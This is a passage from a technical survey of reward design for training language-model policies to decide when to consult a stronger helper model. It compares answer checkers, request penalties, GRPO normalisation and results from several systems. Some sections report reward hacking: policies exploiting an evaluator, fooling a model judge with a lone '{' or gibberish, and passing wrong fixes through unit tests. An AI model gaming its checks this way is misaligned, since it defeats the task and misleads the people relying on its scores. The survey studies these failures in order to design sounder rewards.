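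*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) rechecked 226,000 answers that a widely used math checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common causes were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. It rejected every attempt on 50% of the questions, compared with 35% when the language models judged the answers. On the questions that account for this gap, GRPO with a plain correctness reward learns nothing because every attempt gets the same reward, and adding a penalty for requests would teach the model to ask less.

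The chemistry study shows how exact match can fail on measured quantities. Dariani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require a chain of two to six calls to chemistry tools. One of their rewards combined a score for choosing the right tools with a score for the share of expected tool results that appeared verbatim in the final answer. Only 57% of the numeric results matched exactly, while 92% were within 1% of the right value, a margin most chemists would accept. The verbatim test therefore rejected 38% of the acceptable numbers. This reward gave the least stable training of those compared, which Dariani and colleagues attribute to noise from the verbatim test.

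The damage was limited, since the model's final tool-use scores were close to those from rewards that ignored the answer. The verbatim test also differs from ordinary EM because it accepts values anywhere in the answer and requires every result in the reference chain. An answer that gives the final quantity but omits an intermediate one therefore loses credit too, which may explain some of the instability.

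Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Ten of the 55 chemistry tools query live web services, whose results change. Dariani and colleagues removed 57 of 1,623 training questions because the stored results no longer matched what the tools returned. On such questions, a policy that asks and reports the reply faithfully scores 0. Wan and colleagues used a language model to screen their question sets and discarded 62% of the original training questions as poor. One question, in effect, asked where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed, and its only reference answer was the island of Koh Phi Phi. The crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok, but even a more lenient comparison would have marked "Phuket" wrong.

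Random errors in the reward tend to average out over many updates. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a math test, against 76% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed with 30% flipped. EM's false negatives aren't random, because they depend on how the policy words its answer, and a policy can learn to avoid them. For example, one policy began to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected English. With EM, the policy usually learns to give short answers in the style of the references, which is harmless in a quiz but less desirable in a product.

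### Partial credit for shared words

Token F1 gives credit for the words that an answer shares with the reference. In the notation of *PiCA* (2026), where T_ŷ is the set of words in the answer and T_y the set in the reference,

F1 = 2|T_ŷ ∩ T_y| / (|T_ŷ| + |T_y|).

With several references, the best score counts. *DeepResearcher* (2025) uses F1 as its reward, with −1 for a badly formatted attempt.

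F1 gives partial credit to some correct answers that exact match rejects, but not to those in the table above, which share no words with the reference. It also gives partial credit to wrong answers. Wan and colleagues give the example of a composer born on "2 June 1943", where the answer "June 3, 1943" shares two of three words and scores 0.67. Such credit understates the benefit of asking for help. If a policy always gets one part of a date wrong by itself and is right 90% of the time with help, asking raises accuracy by 0.90 but F1 by only 0.30. If finding the date takes four requests, each with a penalty of 0.1, the total penalty of 0.4 exceeds the gain in F1, so F1 would teach the policy not to ask.

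The policy can also raise its expected F1 score by listing several candidate answers instead of asking for help. If it can't decide whether Cameron comes from Britain or Canada, a single guess scores 0.5 on average under either EM or F1. Answering "Britain, Canada" scores 0 under EM but 0.67 under F1. An even looser score, *cover match*, gives the full reward if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. *R1-Searcher* (2025) found that training on cover match often produced long answers with irrelevant information around the correct one.

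Experiments disagree about whether F1 or EM is the better training reward. *R1-Searcher* trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with EM, cover match and F1 as rewards, and scored each version on three datasets using cover match. The average was 39.7 after training with EM, 59.5 with cover match and 60.6 with F1. Nearly all of EM's deficit came from two of the datasets, since on the third, HotpotQA, it scored 62.0 against 65.4 for F1. Strictness about wording alone would probably have caused a more even loss, so the EM run may have gone wrong in some other way.

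Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite with a model of the same size and seven datasets. Training with EM gave an average EM of 0.422, and training with F1 gave 0.391. The EM-trained model also scored higher on F1, by 0.496 to 0.471. The F1 run had collapsed because the policy increasingly gave no answer. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer earns the same zero as a wrong one, but this is also true of EM, so it can't fully explain why F1 did worse.

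They fixed the F1 reward by deducting 0.1 if the policy gave no answer and another 0.1 if it made no search. Average EM rose to 0.429, slightly above that of the model trained on EM. But the EM reward had no such penalties, so the comparison doesn't show that F1 is better when both rewards have them. The second penalty also doesn't help the policy learn when to ask, because it penalizes answering alone. The two studies used different prompts, training questions and penalties for wrong answers, and any of these could explain why their results disagree.

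### Tolerances and tests

For measured quantities, the obvious fix is to accept any number close enough to the reference. A tolerance of 1% would have accepted most of the rejected values in the chemistry study. But the tolerance has to suit the quantity. For the year 1911, a 1% tolerance accepts every year from 1892 to 1930, so a policy could guess a plausible decade instead of asking for help. Gupta and Joshi report a similar fault in a math checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, even for counts, where an error of one matters more than it does for a distance in meters.

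Programs can be judged by running them on *unit tests*, short checks of what the code does. These tests accept correct programs however they are written, but they can also accept wrong ones. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If the policy can edit the tests or the program that runs them, it may be able to pass without solving the task. In one such experiment, a model exploited the evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and actually solved 1.2% of the problems. A policy that can pass this way gains nothing by asking for help, and its high pass rate when working alone would make help look unnecessary.

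### Judging by meaning

A language model given the question, the reference and the policy's answer can identify "Trojans" as correct. Wan and colleagues replaced F1 with a small commercial model as the training judge and got much better results from a 7-billion-parameter search agent. A different inexpensive judge did about as well. A larger model from the same family as the training judge scored the tests, which could favor a policy trained on that family's judgments. The two models agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers, and when they disagreed, each was wrong about half the time. A manual check of 100 of the larger model's verdicts also found strong agreement. Judging short factual answers against a reference seems to be easy.

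Judges often change the level of the scores without changing the order of the models. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method's pattern of results was the same under a judge as under F1, though the judge's scores were higher overall. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) also found no systematic change in the ranking. But in results from Ma and colleagues on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Search-R1 leads DeepResearcher by 45.4 to 39.6 under F1 and trails it by 60.0 to 61.9 under a judge. All of these comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show what a policy would learn from each score.

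A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still fail once a policy trains against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuning a small judge made it better at recognizing correct math answers. But after about 450 steps of training a policy against this judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while its true performance fell. The policy had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. Larger judges are often, but not always, harder to fool. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and stock opening phrases got wrong answers past Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, and past GPT-4o 15% of the time.

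This weakness matters especially when the model is penalized for asking for help. A meaningless answer that the judge accepts earns 1, while a correct answer obtained from the helper earns 1 minus the penalty. Training then favors fooling the judge over asking for help, however small the penalty is.

One compromise is to run a rule-based check first and send only the rejected answers to a judge. With an off-the-shelf judge, this raised the average math score in *From Accuracy to Robustness* from 55.0 to 57.3 and added 25.7% to training time. The judge can still accept nonsense, because the first check rejects nonsense answers and sends them to the judge. A judge trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning was more robust. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a full training run.

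### Where exact match is still a reasonable choice

EM works best when a question has one short answer and the references cover its common names. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It trains models to give better confidence estimates, which involves checking whether two answers mean the same thing. Using an F1 threshold instead of a model judge for this check lowered AUROC, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, where answers are short names. On MS MARCO, where answers are free-form sentences, the loss reached 0.149. EM is stricter than an F1 threshold, so it would probably do even worse on sentences.

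Exact match works well for names of people and places, whole numbers in a prescribed format, and multiple-choice letters. Multiple choice removes nearly all false negatives but makes guessing easier, so a trainer who wants to know what the policy can do without help should sample several attempts. Measured values need a tolerance, and code needs tests. Explanations and open-ended lists need a judge, preferably one that runs after a rule-based check and is regularly compared with a stronger judge or a person.

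When the policy is learning to ask for help, the trainer should also check separate samples of rejected answers from attempts with and without requests. An overall error rate of 15% could mean 15% in both groups, which would change the incentive to ask only slightly. It could also mean 25% without help and 5% with it, which would teach the policy to ask for help with questions it can already answer.

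## How is the cost of asking put into the reward?

Published rewards combine the checker's score for the final answer with the cost of any requests in four main ways. Some subtract the cost from the reward for every attempt, some subtract it only when the attempt succeeds, some vary it with the difficulty of the question, and some compare attempts at the same question with each other. This choice affects what the policy learns, even if the nominal cost of a request stays the same.

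In the formulas below, *Y* is 1 if the answer is accepted and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of requests. The example is again the question of which country the director of *Titanic* comes from. An attempt can end in "Canada" or "Britain", with or without a request, and the penalty for each request is 0.2.

### Subtracting the cost from every attempt

The simplest reward is

R = Y − cN,

where *c* is the price of a request. A right answer earns 1 without a request and 0.8 with one, while a wrong answer earns 0 or −0.2. Sowietzki and colleagues train their controller ARIA on this reward. The "simple reward" of Huang and colleagues is Y − ρ, where ρ is the share of the response's tokens that the helper wrote.

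With this reward, earlier requests don't affect the decision about the next one, because their cost is the same whatever the policy does now. ARIA's training therefore values a decision partway through a task as the final result minus the penalty for only the consultations from that point on.

The penalty for asking also applies in failed attempts. If every attempt at a question fails, their rewards differ only in this penalty, so the update makes asking less likely. That is right if the helper can't solve the question. But at the start of training, a policy may fail because it doesn't yet know how to phrase a request or use a reply. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can push a policy to avoid tools when it should be learning where they help.

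### Subtracting the cost only from successes

Qian and colleagues use a success-gated reward for xRouter:

R = Y × (K − λC).

Qian and colleagues give a right answer a reward of *K* − λ*C* and a wrong answer 0, where *K* is a fixed bonus for success, *C* is the total cost of the calls, and λ sets how heavily that cost is penalized. If *K* is 1 and each request adds 0.2 to λ*C*, a right answer earns 1 with no requests and 0.8 with one. They wanted a reward that favors cheap successes without discouraging the policy from trying expensive models on hard tasks. Lee and colleagues, who train a model called FlyBy, give another reason for charging only successes, which is that the policy then can't earn reward by failing cheaply.

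Only the ratio of *K* to λ affects which attempts the policy should prefer, since doubling both doubles every reward, though Qian and colleagues describe them as two settings. *K* must also exceed λC for the most expensive attempt. If *K* is 1 and each request reduces the reward by 0.2, a correct answer after six requests would earn −0.2, less than a wrong one. In xRouter, dividing costs by a cap for each turn can limit this problem.

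FlyBy avoids the problem by rescaling costs within each group of attempts at the same question. Its reward is

R = Y × (1 − λĈ), where Ĉ = (cost − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost).

The lowest and highest costs are taken from all attempts in the group, including failed ones. With λ at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues chose, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 if its attempt had the lowest cost and 0.9 if it had the highest.

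### Varying the charge with difficulty

Zeng and colleagues charge more for requests on questions the policy can answer alone. Leaving out their separate terms for format, privacy and vague requests, the reward is

R = Y − β on an easy question with at least one request,

R = Y − βN/N_max on a hard question,

where N_max is the maximum number of turns. They subtract the penalty from right and wrong answers alike. If β is 0.2 and the maximum is four turns, a single request costs 0.2 on an easy question and 0.05 on a hard one. On an easy question the charge doesn't grow with the number of requests, so after the first one, asking again costs nothing.

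Huang and colleagues also have a difficulty-aware reward, which sorts questions into three cases by the results of the whole group of attempts. If at least one attempt succeeds without help, successes without help earn 1.5, successes with help earn 1 − ρ, and wrong answers earn 0. If only attempts with help succeed, those successes earn 1 − ρ and attempts without help earn −1. If every attempt fails, attempts with help earn ρ and the others earn 0.

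A related approach penalizes only the calls that exceed a task's allowance. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks with several tools, the allowance is the number of calls in a reference solution plus some slack, which grows with the length of that solution. If the reference solution uses no tools, the reward is 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. This works when someone can write down the calls a task needs. It is harder to apply to asking a stronger model, because the number of requests a task needs depends on what the policy can already do without help.

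### Comparing attempts with each other

*R1-Searcher++* (2025), the successor to *R1-Searcher*, has no price per search. It gives 1 for a correct answer and adds a bonus to the correct attempts that used the fewest searches:

bonus = min(2σ², η),

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches among correct attempts at the question, and η is a cap. If one correct attempt used no search and another used one, σ² is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.5. If all correct attempts made the same number of searches, there is no bonus. The idea is that large differences among successful attempts are a sign that some of the searches were unnecessary.

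The cap matters because the bonus grows with the square of the spread. The system allows up to eight searches. If half the correct attempts used none and half used eight, the uncapped bonus would be 32, compared with 1 for a correct answer. An attempt that uses one search more than the minimum also misses the same bonus as one that uses seven more.

*Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025) introduced OTC-PO, another method that compares attempts. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO's goal as cutting redundant tool calls without losing correct answers. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC-PO measures efficiency against the fewest calls made in any of the group's correct attempts, a standard that shifts as the policy changes.

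With this method, nobody has to know in advance how many requests a question needs. But if the policy always makes three requests where one would do, the minimum is three and nothing discourages the extra two. A lucky guess can cause the opposite error. If one attempt guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly without asking, the minimum is zero, and attempts that found the answer by asking look wasteful.

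### One question under five rewards

The table gives rewards for the *Titanic* question in three situations, with four attempts in each. The first situation has one attempt of each kind, and each of the other two has two kinds, with two attempts of each. The three-case column shows the difficulty-aware reward of Huang and colleagues, assuming the helper wrote 20% of the text in any attempt with a request. The easy/hard column uses β = 0.2 and a maximum of four turns, and the bonus column uses a cap of at least 0.5.

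| Attempt | Subtraction | Success-gated | Easy/hard | Three-case | Fewest-requests bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Some attempts succeed alone** | | | | | |
| Right, no request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, one request | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Wrong, no request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, one request | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only attempts with a request succeed** | | | | | |
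| Wrong, no request | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Right, one request | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **All attempts fail** | | | | | |
| Wrong, no request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, one request | −0.2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

When some attempts succeed alone, every reward scores an unaided success higher than a success with help. A success with help is still above the group average in every column, so the update reinforces it too, but less strongly. The three-case reward has the largest gap between the two successes, at 0.7. Because half the attempts are right whether or not the policy asks, all five rewards make asking less likely overall.

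When only attempts that include a request succeed, all five rewards encourage asking. Each column contains just two values, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Huang and colleagues use that division, so the three-case reward's penalty of −1 for not asking has no extra effect in this group.

The penalty does have an effect if one of the requests fails. If a wrong answer after a request earns 0, the four rewards are −1, −1, 0.8 and 0. Their average is −0.3, so the update reinforces the failed request because its reward is above average. With subtraction, the rewards would be 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.2, and the update would discourage the failed request most. The penalty of −1 thus encourages asking in general, even when it doesn't help.

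The rewards differ most when all attempts fail. Subtraction and the easy/hard reward then discourage asking, the three-case reward encourages it, and the other two provide no learning signal. In GRPO, the easy/hard penalty of 0.05 would discourage asking as strongly as subtraction's 0.2, because normalizing within the group turns both into an advantage of −1. Zeng and colleagues train with VAPO, which doesn't normalize within groups, so their penalty stays small.

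Huang and colleagues can justify rewarding a failed request because they first removed every question that the helper solved in fewer than half of ten attempts. The helper can usually answer the remaining questions, so when every attempt in a group fails, the model probably needs to make better requests or more of them. The same reward would be harder to justify on unfiltered questions. It is also larger when the helper writes more of the text, whether or not that text is useful.

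### Gated rewards and the ratio of success chances

Suppose again that the policy succeeds with probability *p* alone and *q* if it makes one request. With subtraction, it should ask when q − p is greater than *c*. With a success-gated reward and *K* at 1, carrying on alone earns *p* on average. Asking earns q(1 − c), because the policy pays only if it succeeds. It should therefore ask when

q(1 − c) > p, or q/p > 1/(1 − c).

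With a penalty of 0.2, asking for help raises the expected reward only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.25, regardless of how many percentage points that adds.

| p (alone) | q (with help) | Gain | Ratio | Best choice with subtraction | Best choice with gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.09 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 | Ask | Ask |
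| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | Carry on | Ask |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.00 | Carry on | Ask |

The condition for asking under gating can also be written as q − p > cq. The effective penalty is the nominal penalty, c, multiplied by the chance of success with help, q. On the last task, this is 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008. If the policy can't succeed alone, any chance of success with help justifies a first request at any nominal penalty below 1.

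The operator, however, pays the helper's full fee in every attempt. Suppose a request costs $0.05 and its price in the reward is 0.2, which values a solved task at $0.25. On the last task in the table, one additional success takes 50 requests on average, which cost $2.50. A policy that has learned the gated reward perfectly will make those requests, while one trained with subtraction won't.

Gating is less generous with later requests. If an attempt has already used up an amount *s* of its possible reward, another request is worthwhile only if

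q/p > (1 − s)/(1 − s − c).

With gating and a penalty of 0.2 per request, the first request is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.25. The second has to multiply it by 1.33, the third by 1.5 and the fourth by 2. A fifth request is never worthwhile, because a correct answer after it earns nothing. Gating therefore makes a first request easy to justify on hard tasks, where a small increase in the chance of success is enough, but a long series of requests may not be worthwhile even if the last one would almost certainly solve the task. With subtraction, every request has to raise the chance of success by the same amount.

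The bonus for unaided success in the three-case reward creates a similar but stricter ratio test. On a question that some attempts solve alone, an unaided answer earns 1.5p on average and an answer with help earns q(1 − ρ). Even if the helper writes almost none of the text, asking earns more reward only when it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.5. A policy that is right 65% of the time alone and 95% of the time with help therefore earns more by working alone, even though a request that adds almost no helper text would raise its accuracy by 30 percentage points. The bonus also makes it harder to interpret the reward as setting a price on help, as one usually can with subtraction, because here the bonus affects the decision far more than the cost of the helper's tokens does.

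### How GRPO can cancel the price

The earlier example of four correct attempts had the same advantages at a price of 0.02 as at 0.2. This is true in general. If every attempt in a group is correct and attempt *i* makes Nᵢ requests, its reward is 1 − λNᵢ with either subtraction or gating, where λ is now the price of one request. The group's average reward is 1 − λN̄, and its standard deviation is λs, where N̄ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the number of requests. The advantage is therefore

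Aᵢ = [(1 − λNᵢ) − (1 − λN̄)] / (λs) = −(Nᵢ − N̄)/s.

The penalty weight λ cancels out. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026), which trains vision-language models to decide when a visual tool call is worth making, proves the same result for its own penalty. If the penalty is subtracted from the reward, λ also cancels when every attempt is wrong.

The price still matters in groups with both right and wrong answers. In the first group of the table, the advantages of the two correct attempts under subtraction differ by 0.39 at a price of 0.2 and by 0.04 at a price of 0.02. In the all-correct example, the difference is 2 at either price. As a policy improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so the pressure against asking can grow during training even at a fixed price.

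Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also change how often asking must succeed on hard questions before training encourages it. Suppose the policy never succeeds alone, and two of its four attempts ask for help, with a penalty of 0.2 for asking. Asking raises the expected reward if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If both requests fail, the average advantage for asking is −1, even though the penalty is small. If one succeeds, the average advantage is only +0.39, because the rewards are more spread out and so are divided by a larger standard deviation. Averaged over many such groups, GRPO makes asking more likely only if it succeeds more than about 41% of the time. With 16 attempts, half of which ask for help, the threshold falls to about 26%, because all the requests in a larger group are less likely to fail together.

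The obvious remedy is to stop dividing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and its variant Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". FlyBy uses the undivided version, so λ keeps its effect. In a group of four correct attempts, two at the lowest cost and two at the highest, doubling λ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the advantages from ±0.05 to ±0.1.

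FlyBy's rescaling, however, makes the penalty depend on how an attempt's cost compares with the others in its group, so λ can't be read as a penalty per dollar. If a group has two correct attempts that cost $0.0010 and $0.0011, they earn rewards of 1 and 0.9, the same as if they had cost $0.0010 and $0.0100. A failed attempt can also change the penalty for a successful one. If a failure costs $0.0005 and a success costs $0.0006, the success loses the full 0.1. If a third attempt fails at a cost of $0.0100, the same success loses only about 0.001.

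Dropping the division can also cause trouble when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The model used the right format in 76% of its answers with ordinary GRPO but in 0% without the division, averaged over five runs, although its accuracy was almost the same. But FlyBy was trained without the division and still learned to ask for help, after a warm-up on examples of correctly formatted requests.

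*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately before combining them. If the trainer applies λ after that step, λ no longer cancels out, but normalization removes the size of the difference in request counts. A group whose rollouts make either one or two requests then gets the same cost advantages as a group whose rollouts make either one or ten.

In *When Should a VLM Look?*, the advantage depends on both the penalty per call, λ, and the number of calls. The paper subtracts the group average from both the correctness reward and the call penalty, but divides only the correctness reward by its standard deviation, with a minimum divisor of 0.15. When every attempt in a group is correct, the advantage is therefore −λ(Nᵢ − N̄), where Nᵢ is the attempt's number of calls and N̄ is the group average. If two attempts make no calls and two make one each, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1 at λ = 0.2, and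 +0.01 and −0.01 at λ = 0.02. The paper sets λ low enough that, in groups with both correct and wrong attempts, every correct attempt's advantage is at least 1.5 higher than every wrong one's.

*R1-Searcher++* normalizes over the whole batch of questions instead of within each group. All questions then share the same divisor, so a small difference in the cost of asking on one question doesn't become as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on another.

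### What counts as cost

The rewards also measure different things. Suppose a policy writes 2,000 tokens and can get help in two ways. It can send one 50-token request to a strong helper that replies with 1,500 tokens, or three 50-token requests to a cheap helper that replies with 100 tokens each time. The prices below are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlyBy's most expensive and cheapest helpers.

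| Measure | One long reply | Three short replies |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 3 |
| Tokens from the helper | 1,500 | 300 |
| Helper's share of the text | 43% | 13% |
| Fees for the helper | $0.0013 | $0.00007 |

The long reply takes a third as many requests, but its fees are about 19 times higher. A policy penalized for each request would learn to send one broad question, while a policy penalized for fees would learn to send several narrow questions to the cheap helper.

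Requests are easy to count, and a fixed penalty for each one is reasonable if they all cost about the same. Sowietzki and colleagues deliberately ration access to the advisor by number of requests. But their advisor reads the full record of the task, so a request near the end usually involves more text than one at the start, even though the penalty is the same.

**Turns** reflect how often the policy has to stop and wait. Zeng and colleagues count every exchange with the helper, including those in which the helper only asks for more context. Because the policy can send several requests in one turn, *Synthesize and Reward* counts each call, so a step with three parallel calls uses three calls of the allowance.

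**The helper's share of the text** can serve as the penalty for asking. It always lies between 0 and 1 and can be calculated without a price list. In the system of Huang and colleagues, the helper typically writes about 1% of the text or less, so the penalty is usually about 0.01 or lower. However, the share doesn't count the text the helper reads. Every call includes the question and everything written so far, yet a ten-token reply to a 2,000-token text counts as only about 0.5%. The penalty also falls if the policy writes more text of its own.

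Measuring cost in **money** accounts for price differences between helpers. Qian and colleagues add up the token costs of all external calls, plus fixed overheads, over the whole task, because saving money on one turn can lead to more expensive work later. They also include model prices in the policy's input and vary them during training, so that the policy learns to use the current prices instead of memorizing which model was cheap.

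Lee and colleagues include the cost of running the policy itself. They calculate

cost = hourly GPU price / 3,600 × (tokens read / reading speed + tokens written / writing speed) + helper fees,

with speeds in tokens per second. Their GPU cost $3.49 an hour, and the 4-billion-parameter policy wrote about 5,166 tokens per second. That comes to about $0.19 per million tokens, almost exactly what the cheapest helper charged for its output. A thousand tokens of the policy's own reasoning therefore cost about as much as a thousand tokens from that helper.

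Asking can therefore save money. Writing 4,000 tokens without help costs about $0.00075. Writing 2,000 tokens and sending the three short requests from the table costs about $0.00045, not counting the small cost of reading. Lee and colleagues give the example of asking for a theorem instead of deriving it. A reward based only on the number of requests would penalize the policy for choosing the cheaper option. The comparison could differ on a user's own device, where no one rents the GPU.

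### Choosing the price

In principle, the penalty for a request is its cost divided by the value of a correct answer. Research groups usually train with a few different penalties instead and compare the results. Qian and colleagues trained three versions of xRouter with different cost penalties (λ), and Zeng and colleagues tried several penalty weights up to 0.8.

Lee and colleagues tried λ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They chose 0.1 because the lowest value allowed more use of expensive helpers, while the highest sometimes gave correct attempts a negative advantage. Training on groups of eight attempts mostly explains why this happened at 0.2 and not at 0.1. With λ at 0.1, a correct attempt earns at least 0.9, so it can fall below the group's average only if all eight are correct. With λ at 0.2, a correct attempt can also fall below the average when one of the eight is wrong. For example,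 if six correct attempts earn 1, an expensive correct one earns 0.8 and the wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.85. The update then discourages the expensive correct attempt even though the model does not yet answer the question reliably.

A large penalty for asking can also make correct and wrong answers score the same. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each request subtracts 0.2, a correct answer after five requests earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with no requests. *CARE-PO* notes that an efficiency reward can make all the scores in a group equal, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. The penalty per request times the maximum number of requests should therefore stay well below 1.

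Trying different values of the cost penalty λ takes much less computation for ARIA than for a language model, because ARIA's controller is a table with 24 states. Sowietzki and colleagues could reuse the attempts from training with λ at 0.10, recalculate the rewards with λ at 0.35 and 0.50, and rebuild the table without running new training tasks. This isn't the same as training again, because the attempts still reflect the choices of a controller trained with λ at 0.10. That value gave the best balance of success and cost on software tasks, but it was the lowest of the three, so an even lower one might have been better.

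If the operator knows the budget but not the price, the training algorithm can adjust the price itself. Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation with Training Wheels*, did this for a small model that could ask a larger one to write individual tokens in translations and summaries. If the budget *b* is the allowed share of tokens from the larger model, each token adds

λb if the small model writes it,

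λ(b − 1) if the larger model writes it.

With a budget of 10% and λ at 1, each token from the small model adds 0.1 to the reward and each token from the larger model subtracts 0.9. In a text of 100 tokens, the total is zero if ten come from the larger model and −10 if twenty do. The algorithm raises λ when recent attempts exceed the budget and lowers it toward zero when they stay within budget. The small model also receives reward for writing tokens to which the larger model assigns high probability, so this is not a pure outcome reward.

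Liu and colleagues trained one model for six budgets, from 0% to 50%, and stated the budget in the prompt with phrases such as "With light teacher use". A user can choose how much help to allow without training another model. The same method would need care with GRPO. When every attempt in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so raising or lowering λ to meet the budget would have no effect in that group.

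## What have models trained this way learned to do?

Testing the trained model is the only way to find out what it learned from the reward. Accuracy alone is a poor test because a model can become more accurate by asking for help with everything. The published studies therefore report both accuracy and interaction costs, and some also check whether the model asked for help when it needed it.

### Measuring good asking

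Sowietzki and colleagues place each system between two reference points, the cheap model working alone and the expensive model working alone. The *performance gap recovered* is

(S − S₁) / (S₂ − S₁),

where S is the system's success rate, S₁ is the cheap model's and S₂ is the expensive model's. They calculate the system's share of the extra cost in the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, where the reference points are 18% of tasks for $11.48 and 62% for $45.90, the cheap model solved 48% for $22.09 when their controller, ARIA, timed its advice. ARIA thus recovered 68% of the gap for 31% of the extra cost.

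Sending a random third of the tasks to the expensive model would recover about a third of the gap between the two models for a third of the extra cost, and the same holds for any other fraction. The *excess recovery* is the share of the gap recovered minus the share of the extra cost. It is 0 for a random mix and 0.37 for ARIA. AutoMix, a cascade in which the cheap model checks its own answer to decide whether to hand over the task, solved 52% of the tasks, more than ARIA. But it cost $59.68, more than using the expensive model for every task, so its excess recovery was −0.63.

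Zeng and colleagues look at the requests themselves. Using their split between easy questions, which the policy can answer alone, and hard ones, they define the *interaction necessity score* as

½ × (share of easy questions with no request + share of hard questions with a request).

A policy that always asks gets 0 on the first share and 1 on the second, so it scores 50%. A policy that never asks gets 1 and 0, and one that asks at random on 30% of all questions gets 0.7 and 0.3, so both also score 50%. The score equals 50% plus half the difference between the request rates on hard and easy questions, so it rises above 50% only if the policy asks more often on hard questions.

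This score doesn't depend on whether the helper could answer the question. A request counts as good even when neither model can answer, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments the helper alone got only 42.5% of the questions right. The score also leaves out how many requests the policy makes on a question and what they cost.

Neither measure separates the benefit of good timing from the benefit of access to a stronger model. If advice helps at almost any moment, a policy that asks at arbitrary moments will still improve. *Random placement* controls for this by giving the cheap model about the same number of requests at randomly chosen points, so any advantage over it comes from timing.

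### How much help adds

Zeng and colleagues trained small policies to consult Qwen3-235B. They rewrote ordinary quiz questions to include personal details that the policy should not pass on. In one question, the user's cousin lives where Kevin's family goes in *Home Alone 2*, and the user asks where the cousin lives. The training questions came from two datasets and the test questions from six. Exact match for Qwen3-4B rose from 20.96 to 38.34.

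In RelayLLM, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a larger model, Qwen3-8B, as its helper on six sets of math problems. Average accuracy rose from 42.5% to 49.52%, although the helper wrote only 1.07% of the text.

Lee and colleagues' system, FlyBy, let a 4-billion-parameter policy choose among three helpers of increasing strength and price. The test set contained 1,158 hard problems in mathematics, science, medicine and other subjects, each of which the untrained policy had solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts. The main measure, *pass@8* (the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct), rose from 21.2% to 46.0%.

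The table compares these results with ARIA's on software tasks. The share of the gap recovered is calculated from the scores in each row. FlyBy's "helper alone" score is for the strongest of its three helpers.

| Setting | Alone | With help | Helper alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions, Qwen3-4B | 21.0 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 81% |
| Quiz questions, Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 43.1 | 42.5 | 104% |
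| Mathematics, RelayLLM 1.7B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 54.1 | 60% |
| Hard problems, FlyBy 4B, best of eight attempts | 21.2 | 46.0 | 56.9 | 69% |
| Hard problems, FlyBy 4B, one attempt | 4.8 | 16.9 | 43.6 | 31% |
| Software tasks, ARIA | 18.0 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 68% |

FlyBy's results look much better with eight attempts than with one. Users who can check answers, for instance by running code, may benefit from eight attempts. Most users see a single answer, and with one attempt the policy more than tripled its accuracy but closed less than a third of the gap.

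Some of each gain could come from the training itself, since a model that practices answering questions may improve without any helper. Huang and colleagues checked this in two ways in RelayLLM. They trained the same small model with GRPO and no helper, and it reached 44.06%. They also blocked the finished RelayLLM policy from making requests, and its accuracy averaged about 44.2% over the six tests. So roughly 1.7 points of the 7-point gain remained without help, and 5.4 depended on it.

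Lee and colleagues also trained their base model by reinforcement learning without a helper, using the same number of attempts per problem. Pass@8 rose only from 21.2% to 21.6%, so training alone doesn't explain FlyBy's gain.

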